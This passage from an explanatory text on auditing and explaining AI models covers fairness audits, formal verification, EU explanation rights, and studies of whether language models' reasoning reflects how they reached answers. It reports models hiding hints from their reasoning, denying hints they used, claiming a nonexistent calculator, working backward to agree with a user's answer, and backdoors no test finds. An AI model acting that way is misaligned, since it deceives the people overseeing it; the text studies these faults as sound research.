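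Differences between groups are also hard to measure. If two groups each have 300 sick patients and a true miss rate of 20%, their measured rates will often differ by several percentage points, and by more than 6 in about one audit in 20. A finding of "no significant difference" in an audit of this size can't rule out a real difference of a few points.

The bound holds only if the cases are independent and the tester draws them at random from the population in which people will use the model. Ten scans of one patient, for example, do not count as ten cases. Someone must also know the right answers and recognise every failure. Even one failure in 3,000 cases raises the bound to about 1 in 630.

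That last assumption often fails when a model moves to another hospital. Suppose a model never fails on X-rays from fixed machines but fails on 30% of those from portable ones. At the first hospital, portable machines produce 1 in 1,000 X-rays, so the overall failure rate is 0.03%, and a test of 3,000 cases has about a 41% chance of finding no failures. At a second hospital, portable machines produce half of the X-rays, so the failure rate is 15%, far above the bound that was correct at the first.

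Yang and colleagues found that fairness can change in the same way. They tested their networks on X-rays from other hospitals in 16 combinations of task and attribute. In five of these, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston had only a weak positive correlation with fairness elsewhere. Networks that held less demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. A hospital that adopts a model should therefore repeat the audit on its own patients.

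### Auditing outcomes

An *outcome audit* compares a model's answers with the truth, separately for each group. Auditors need no theory of how the model works and can apply the same measures to people. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a chest X-ray model with board-certified radiologists and found consistently larger gaps between groups in the model's diagnoses than in the radiologists'. The people most often underdiagnosed included women, younger patients and Black patients. A heatmap could not have shown whether the model was less fair than the doctors it might replace.

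Explanations are a poor substitute for measuring error and bias directly. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a language model to predict which human rights had been at issue in European court cases. They then added a training penalty meant to reduce stereotypes. The explanations became less sufficient in all five training runs, but the disparities between groups did not shrink. Someone looking only at the explanations would have seen a change but could not have told whether the model had become fairer.

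Audits have limits too. An auditor needs to know people's race or sex, which many organisations don't record, so Gichoya and colleagues recommend including self-reported race in medical datasets. The auditor may also not know the correct outcome. For example, a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. An audit of past cases covers only the kinds of case that occurred, but the auditor can also query the model directly with invented cases, such as copies of an application with a different postcode.

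### Proving that a model cannot fail

*Formal verification* aims to prove that a model satisfies a stated condition for every input in some range. For example, if the credit score is 3 times income minus 2 times debt, with income between 2 and 4 and debt between 0 and 1, the lowest possible score is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. This calculation proves that every applicant in those ranges scores at least 4, including the infinitely many possible applicants nobody has tested.

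Networks are harder to verify because many of their units switch between two states, passing a number on or replacing it with zero. Within any one combination of states the network is linear, and a verifier can bound it as above. But 300 units can form 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Good verifiers rule out most combinations without examining them, or use approximate bounds that cover many at once. If those bounds are too loose, the verifier can't determine whether the condition holds.

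In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex on networks that had 300 such units and were designed to help drones avoid collisions. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. By the mid-2020s, verifiers were still far from handling large language models, but they could handle some image networks with millions of weights, though usually only for tiny changes to one picture at a time.

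Verification is difficult partly because of a model's size and partly because someone has to state the condition mathematically. A lender could ask for proof that two applicants who differ only in postcode always get the same answer, and for a small model a verifier might provide it. That proof would not rule out bias through other proxies. Nobody can write down a formula for "every X-ray that shows pneumonia", so a verifier can't prove that a model never misses it. An audit can estimate how often a model is wrong about the world in the cases it samples, while verification can guarantee a narrower property without exceptions.

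Both audits and explanations become less reliable when someone wants to hide a fault. Popoola and Sheppard report that developers can build a model whose explanations conceal its discrimination. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a model can contain behaviour that no efficient test of its outputs will find.

### What European law asks of an explanation

A company that has to explain a refusal may prefer not to reveal a fault, even an unintended one. The EU's highest court considered a dispute over such an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. When she asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information, including a score, that suggested her credit was very good. It added that it had given certain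 personal data "equal weighting".

The court ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people in her position a genuine right to an explanation, settling a question on which Wachter and colleagues had taken the opposite view in 2017. The company must describe the procedure and principles it *actually applied*, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

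The Austrian court had also asked how to check that such an explanation was true. Its expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the formula, the customer's value for each factor, and the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The EU court did not give her a right to all of this. A company that says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A national law can't exclude trade secrets in advance.

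Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, later amendments set 2 December 2027 as the application date for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services.

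### Explanations from an interested party

These rights rest on the assumption that an explanation will help someone challenge a decision, but the organisation that made the decision usually supplies the explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish such adversarial settings from cooperative ones in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A developer debugging her own model wants to find its faults, whereas a bank that expects a complaint has an incentive to choose an explanation that is hard to contest.

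The bank can influence the explanation without lying, because it can choose among several reasonable explanation methods, as well as the settings for each method, the reference data and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the same medical data. The models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ considerably even for a patient who received the same prediction from both. On a standard set of German credit data, the researchers found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person.

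Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who would have got it with either £5,000 more income or a different postcode. The bank can truthfully tell her about the income and leave out the postcode. The explanation would be accurate but omit the fact she most needs for a discrimination claim.

Bordt and colleagues go further, arguing that a complicated black-box model generally has no "true internal reason" for a decision. This is too strong if it means no statement about the model's reasons can be true or false. The question of whether a different postcode would have changed the bank's decision has a definite answer, as Shanklin and colleagues' defence of faithfulness implies. The problem is that the bank chooses which question to answer.

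An independent examiner could choose the questions herself. She needs to be able to query the model even to check that the bank's explanations are consistent with its decisions. Bordt and colleagues argue that once she can do that, she should ignore the explanations and test the decisions, using her own data and measures of fairness. They accept that nobody yet knows exactly which legal requirements she could check this way. The applicant normally has no such access, but the General Data Protection Regulation already lets regulators obtain all the information they need for their tasks. A regulator could use that power to have the bank rerun the application with a different postcode.

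## Language models' explanations of their own answers

A *self-explanation* is a language model's own written account of why it gave an answer. It looks more like human reasoning than any heatmap does, because people also give their reasons in words. For example, a bank that refuses a loan can choose which explanation to give. If the bank uses a language model, the applicant may ask the model for its reasons, hoping to avoid the bank's choice of explanation. The model will reply fluently, with the kind of reasons a loan officer might give.

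### Where the human tone comes from

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. It calculates how likely each possible token is to follow the text so far, then picks one. Its training text includes many passages in which people explain sums, diagnoses and verdicts, so it has learned what explanations look like. Its own explanations would therefore sound human even if they had no connection with how it reached its answers, which makes their human tone very weak evidence that it decided as a person would.

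When a user asks a language model for the reasons behind an answer, the model runs again and generates more text. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that this second run has no access to the process that produced the answer, so the new text can't be a report of that process. One of Sarkar's examples is the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given them were real. ChatGPT had made the cases up, but it replied that they were real and that legal databases contained them.

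The argument is right about the lawyers' mistake, but its premise is too strong. A Transformer can use its internal states from earlier positions, as well as the words there, when it produces each new token. So a model could in principle report something about how it reached an answer it just gave. But learning to imitate people's explanations doesn't require it to use that information, so researchers have to check case by case whether a self-explanation is true.

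### Carrying the one

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's explanation of its answer with the calculation that produced the answer. They asked Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95 without writing any steps. They then traced its internal computation, using methods described in the next section, and found two calculations running in parallel.

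- **Approximate size.** One path treated the problem as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and arrived at a sum near 92.
- **Exact last digit.** The other path used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers had traced a different one in the model.

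The account is partly true, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, and many people also know such sums by heart. But a pupil has to finish the ones column before the tens, whereas the model estimated the size of the sum without first working out the carried digit. The model and the pupil get the same answer from the same numbers by different procedures, so they are weakly but not strongly equivalent. A teacher who read the model's account would wrongly conclude that it adds as a pupil does, and setting more sums would not reveal the mistake as long as both methods gave the right answers.

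Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch may have arisen because the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. Nothing in its training forced the two skills to agree. People also misreport their reasons, as the shoppers who chose between identical stockings did. The model's mistake is particularly misleading because it wrongly reports using the procedure that people use.

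This is one example from a model released in 2024, and the tracing is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The example shows that a right answer can come with a convincing but false account of the method, though it can't show how often this happens.

### Reasoning that comes before the answer

The model described its method only after it had written "95", so the description cannot have influenced the answer. *Chain-of-thought* reasoning comes before the answer and can help cause it, because the model calculates each new token from the text so far, including what it has written itself. If the model had written out the carrying first, it could have used those steps. Developers train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought before answering.

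Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can still misdescribe how the model reached that answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced one case in which the description was accurate. The model had to find the square root of 0.64 and wrote that it was working from the square root of 64, which the tracing confirmed. In another case, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation.

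In the last problem, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 internally, wrote down 0.8 as the value of the cosine, and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The written steps look like an ordinary calculation that confirms the user's answer. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, a wrong suggestion did not change the result.

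### The hint experiment

Tracing takes hours of expert work even for a short prompt. A simpler test needs only queries and the model's written reasoning:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint in the prompt, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
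4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the hint.

If the model switches to the hinted option on 100 questions and the hint appears in 40 of its explanations for those answers, the rate is 40%. As with covering a hospital tag on an X-ray, the change in the answer reveals an influence even if the explanation omits it. Some switches may be chance, since a model that is guessing will sometimes pick the hinted option.

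Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Their cues included an expert's supposed opinion and a pattern in where the right answers appeared in earlier examples. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these cues systematically changed models' answers to difficult reasoning questions, but the written reasoning did not mention them. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this rules out the possibility that a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning, because a cue that left no trace in the reasoning could not then change the answer.

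In 2025, Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For more troubling hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

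Anthropic then trained models in a setting that rewarded them for choosing wrong answers indicated by hints. The models learned to choose these answers in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote arguments for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's illustration, a hint indicates that fish is the food that increases cancer risk, and the model argues at length that it does. Someone who knew little about nutrition could easily mistake this argument for the model's reason.

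### Newer models and disputed rates

Young repeated the experiment in 2026 with 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions with several kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers, and text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. By Claude Sonnet 4's classification, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it.

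Young also used a second method, which searched the reasoning for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods often disagreed:

| What the hint contained | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
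| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grading program expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The difference is largest for the expert's opinion, probably because the word search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model can mention the professor but then argue from the facts, as if the professor's opinion made no difference.

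These rates can vary between studies of the same model. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Anthropic also included some hints that pointed to the right answer, which could have contributed to the difference. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

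Readers are much less likely to learn about a hint if they see only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers. All 12 models showed a gap, from 19.4 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 for Step-3.5-Flash. Young concludes that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

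### What silence about a hint shows

When a hint changes a model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation omits a cause of the answer, but the rest may still be true. Suppose a colleague's remark makes a doctor think of pneumonia, and she then finds signs of it on the scan. Even if her report leaves out the remark, the signs it lists can still be her reasons for the diagnosis. But if an explanation denies that there was a hint, that denial is false even if the rest is true. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that researchers have documented reasoning models writing that they saw no hints in a question while using one to answer it.

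Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments confuse false explanations with incomplete ones. They tested whether reasoning that never mentions a hint can still carry the hint's influence to the answer. To do this, they combined the question with and without the hint, $x_h$ and $x$, with the reasoning the model had written in each case, $c_h$ and $c$. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer, the two effects are

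$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(x_h,c)-p(x,c)\bigr],\qquad \text{indirect}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)\bigr]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over questions. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% with neither the hint nor the reasoning it produced. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 40%, so the direct effect is 30 points. Removing the hint and inserting the reasoning that the model wrote under its influence gives 35%, so the indirect effect is 25 points.

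With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the hint affected the answers partly through the reasoning. In another test, Zaman and Srivastava replaced reasoning that did not mention the hint with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question. For one model, at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor close to 90% of the time. For the other two, this figure stayed below 50%, and extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or visual marks. This suggests that some omissions result from selecting what to include, but it doesn't help someone who sees only one explanation. The program that checked for mentions found only 31% of them, and 64% of those it reported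 were false. They repeated some of their tests using only explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

Their results refute the idea that reasoning which omits a hint must have no effect on the answer. But reasoning can help cause an answer and still misrepresent where the answer came from. In the cosine problem, the written value of 0.8 led to the final answer of 4, but the model had taken 0.8 from the user's answer rather than from the cosine. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) concludes that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Zaman and Srivastava could accept that it is not sufficient, since they do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful.

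### Tasks that require written reasoning

The hints in Anthropic's study were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything about them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the hints harder in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It used mathematics questions that the models could not solve, with whole-number answers instead of multiple-choice options, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint. One of the 131 hints gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin-like text. The line has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056.

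METR examined 21,272 runs in which the models needed written reasoning to work out the clue. Only three runs had reasoning that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned using a clue. This is strong evidence that when a model has to write to solve a problem, the writing contains the real calculation. The prompts were somewhat unnatural, because METR had to word them so that the models would use the clues reliably.

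METR's standard was also lenient. In its example, a model uses the clue "7 + 8 × 2" but writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. METR counts this as faithful because the reasoning includes all the arithmetic, but it would mislead someone who wants to know where the model got the calculation. When METR required the reasoning to mention the clue, the models often failed, even with complex clues.

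Dhoot and Hao (2026) found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5. They compared simple hints with coded ones such as "(X + D) mod 4", where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and the hinted answer is C. With simple hints, every model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that answer when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for GPT-5.5. With coded hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and the models that followed the hints generally wrote out the decoding. But the models seldom followed coded hints at all, and the experiment can't show whether they were unable to use them silently or just less inclined to.

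Whether a task requires writing depends on the model. Most of the models had to write out their steps to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. As models learn to do more in a single step, there may be fewer tasks for which the written steps have to be the ones that produce the answer. But models often write down what they could have worked out silently. In an additional test with coded hints, the models never left more than 30% of the hints they followed unmentioned, even when they could decode the hints without writing.

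A language model's written reasoning on a hard problem is the closest equivalent to the evidence Newell and Simon collected when people thought aloud while solving puzzles. Researchers can compare its sequence of intermediate states with a person's, but only at the level of the written steps. For example, "36 + 59 = 95" can be a genuine step in a longer solution without showing that the model did the addition by a method not taught in schools.

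### What models can report about themselves

Some self-reports reflect a model's internal state. Young cites earlier research that found language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. Researchers can check such a prediction against the result without interpreting the model's reasons.

Anthropic traced part of the mechanism behind the reply "I don't know" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but internal features that respond to familiar names can switch this default off. It therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declines one about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't know. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model stated that Batkin plays chess. The reply "I don't know" thus depends on a real internal signal, but the signal can be wrong. If the model recognizes a name but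 has no facts about the person, it may invent an answer.

Even reasons that a model gives after its answer can be correct. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances, then explained that the case pointed to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt had not named the condition, but features representing it were active before the model answered. The model had also represented gallbladder disease, and when the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, it suggested asking about loss of appetite, a symptom of that disease. Its stated reason was therefore one of the causes of its original answer.

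In another case, a man had swollen ankles and was short of breath, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. It explained that chest pain could indicate a heart attack and would make the case more urgent. This time the researchers could not tell from the tracing whether the model had weighed the competing diagnoses, or whether the urgency had affected its choice. This explanation and the one in the previous case are both medically sensible, and a doctor reading them could not tell that only the earlier one was supported by evidence from inside the model.

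## Looking inside the model, or building it to be readable

Lindsey and colleagues could confirm one of the two medical explanations because they had evidence from inside the model. Researchers who collect such evidence call their field *mechanistic interpretability*. Others would rather build models that people can read from the start. Both groups hope to explain how a model gets from its input to its output, which a heatmap doesn't show.

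### Finding information in the activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict some fact about the input from a network's activations. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a loan model infers applicants' religion. She records the model's activations for 2,000 applicants whose religion she knows and trains a probe to predict religion from those activations. If the probe then predicts religion well for new applicants, the activations contain that information. Yang and colleagues did much the same when they retrained the last step of their X-ray networks to predict age, race and sex.

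The loan model may still ignore the information. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model doesn't use what the probe found. They cite studies in which probes recovered information accurately even from randomised representations. A probe also finds only what the investigator thought to look for.

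A *sparse autoencoder* needs no such list. It rests on the idea that a network represents more features than it has units, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. This would explain why a single unit can respond to cats, foxes and cars. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations, $x$, from a large dictionary of directions $d_j$:

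$$x\approx\sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many features at once, so most $z_j$ are zero for any given input. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "legal terminology".

The names can be convincing even when the features are partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary autoencoders on a language model's activations, as well as handicapped versions in which they fixed the directions or activation patterns at random values or kept them close to those values. The handicapped versions did about as well as the ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). In artificial data with 3,200 known features,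 three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation but found only 7–9% of the features. As with the saliency maps from untrained networks, a sensible-looking result is weak evidence that the method has found what the model learned.

### Changing the activations

Researchers can also change an activation and see whether the answer changes, much as covering a hospital tag tests whether a network relies on it. *Ablation* sets a feature to zero or to its average, *steering* adds to it, and *patching* replaces it with the value it had on a different input.

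Such interventions are stronger evidence than correlations because two features can be active on the same inputs even when only one affects the answer. Switching them off one at a time can show which one does, even if recordings of their activations cannot. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Ordinary prompts produce only some combinations of activations, and an intervention can produce others. Two models could therefore give the same outputs for every recorded combination but respond in opposite ways to the same intervention.

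In one example from Guo and colleagues, the language model Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a correlation-based method ranked first for this task barely changed that probability, but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues recommend using the gradient of the output to predict what an intervention will do. Across four models, this gave the right direction for 91–97% of the removals that had any effect, compared with 17–35% for predictions from probes.

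Interventions can mislead too, because removing units can impair a model's answers even if those units don't hold the knowledge behind them. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model to choose the capital of a country from two options, and found 12 units whose removal cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Removing 12 random units did almost nothing. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 units' values with those from questions about other countries, the preference hardly changed. The units had nearly the same values for every question, so they did not determine which capital the model preferred.

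Patching gave a more informative result for questions with two steps. For one question about *The Lion King*, a model has to identify the main character, Simba, before it can give the answer, Scar. Yavuz asked the model who the main character was and copied the values of 12 units from that run into its run on the two-step question. The answer changed to "Simba". Answers changed in the same way for most such questions in three model families, but never when random units were used. Part of the effect came from simply disrupting the model, since values copied from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer.

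### SHAP scores for internal features

Researchers may use an attribution method to decide which of a model's thousands of internal features matter. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested one such method, SHAP, on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They trained probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and used SHAP to score how much each feature mattered. Then they steered 116 features, one at a time, and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

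| Comparison | Linear probe | Small neural network as probe |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP score and size of the actual effect | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| SHAP score and direction of the actual effect | −0.05 | −0.16 |

The correlations for size are weak, and those for direction are not distinguishable from zero. When the neural network was the probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third attribution method agreed with one another much better, at 0.42 to 0.80. Three methods that identify the same feature may therefore all be wrong about what it does in the model.

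SHAP explained a probe's output, whereas the interventions measured GPT-2's, and the probe may have relied on features that GPT-2 does not use. So these figures don't show that SHAP misdescribed the probes. But an investigator who wants to understand GPT-2 could be misled either by a wrong explanation of the probe or by a probe that works differently from GPT-2.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that had not about 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, it did so 52% of the time, close to chance. The tests covered one layer of one small model, and the correlations for size were not consistent when the researchers repeated the analysis with different samples of features.

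### Many accounts of one small network

Even the results of a perfect set of interventions may fit several procedures. For example, the logical function XOR returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One procedure checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is. The two procedures always give the same answer through different steps.

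In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers looked for explanations in two ways.

- **From the network to the procedure.** They tried every *circuit*, or part of the network that connects inputs to outputs, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, they could interpret the units of each circuit as logic gates in about 536 different ways.
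- **From the procedure to the network.** They took two procedures for XOR and looked for groups of units that responded to interventions exactly as the procedures' intermediate steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

Most of these accounts are incompatible with one another. In a larger set of small networks, every network had more than one circuit interpretation. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations, though still many.

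Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to correct an output, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a model follows the human procedure, because people might use only one of the matching procedures.

The same problem occurs in language models. In 17 of the 28 cases where Yavuz's 12 units changed the preferred answer, either of two non-overlapping groups of those units was enough to change it. But different circuits can each capture part of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to continue a repeated sequence, for instance by writing D after "A B C D … A B C". The circuits for rare words had different connections from those for common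 words. Yet connections specific to one set of words also worked for the others, and in the four larger models a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in control networks known to use two mechanisms.

Mahale (2026) found less reassuring results in *Explanation Multiplicity*, which examines what would happen if a company used circuits to write the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires. Mahale ran published circuit-finding methods on GPT-2 Small with thousands of combinations of reasonable settings, and used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about how the model works. Pairs of combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. Even when circuits were the same size and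 the statements left size out, 27% of pairs gave different locations. The circuits also behaved differently, so they were not interchangeable descriptions of one mechanism.

The two studies are compatible, because Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method. They also used different tasks, and Mahale tested only one model. But a company preparing its own documentation chooses the method, just as a bank chooses which explanation to give a rejected applicant.

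Suppose a network has two parallel pathways and either is enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing just one of the pathways, whichever it is, passes the usual test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that also intervening on single components can settle which account is right in this case. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a guarantee that a circuit will stay the same when the examples used to find it change within set limits. A stable circuit is easier to check, but it may still be the wrong one.

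The inference to human likeness rests on four premises. Interventions give the most support to the first, that the explanation is true of the model. They support the second, that the explanation fits only one way of deciding, as far as they rule out other ways. They give limited support to the third, which concerns cases nobody has inspected. Yavuz's units, for example, had similar effects when the question was reworded but much weaker effects on other questions. Research on internal computation can also test the fourth premise, because it describes steps that people can compare with human ones. Lindsey and colleagues made this comparison for addition and found that the steps were different.

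### Rudin's case for readable models

A developer can choose a model whose procedure people can follow, rather than reconstruct a model's procedure after training. Rudin argues, for five reasons, that developers should do this for high-stakes decisions.

1. **A separate explanation must be wrong somewhere.** If it matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. It may also predict the model's outputs from different features. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, with a formula that included race. COMPAS itself may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.
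2. **Explanations leave out too much.** In one example, the heatmap for why a picture might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the one for why it might show a flute.
3. **People can't easily combine a black box with other knowledge.** COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it.
4. **Complicated systems invite mistakes.** COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error.
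5. **Readable models are often just as accurate.** If so, people gain nothing by accepting the other four problems.

The first reason is too sweeping. An explanation such as "You would have got the loan with £5,000 more income" can be true even though nobody could rebuild the lender's model from it. The fifth reason is the most disputed and the most important, because a hospital might reasonably accept a less readable model that saved more lives.

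Rudin's main example is a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

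This list was about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data. CORELS searches for the list that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but CORELS found it for these data in under a minute.

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns data with meaningful features, such as age and number of offences, and it is well supported there. In Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Understanding the results led to larger gains, because the team found and corrected problems in the data. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that predicts by taking a weighted average of known cases and shows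 the weights. Across 55 datasets, its accuracy was within 0.2% of its opaque counterpart's. But a neural network still determines which cases count as similar, so only the final averaging step is readable.

Readable models also take more work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of 16 methods on 216 datasets, found that models designed to be as short as possible took significantly longer to train. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) adds that matching a black box's accuracy requires building in a lot of expert knowledge. For photographs and free text, where a single pixel or letter means little, Rudin claims only that developers can add some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Rudin would let a company use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions only if no readable model performed equally well. This rule doesn't require settling the general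 dispute first, because the company would have to look for a readable alternative in each case.

A short list of rules satisfies the first three premises almost completely, because the list is the model, states a single procedure, and applies to every case. It does not satisfy the fourth, because a judge who considered only age, sex and prior offences would not be doing the job.

The list also has a fault that anyone can see and object to without a heatmap or an audit. It predicts that a 19-year-old man with no prior offences will be arrested, but that a woman of the same age with the same record will not. Reading the list will not reveal every bias, however, because criminal history can act as a proxy for race.

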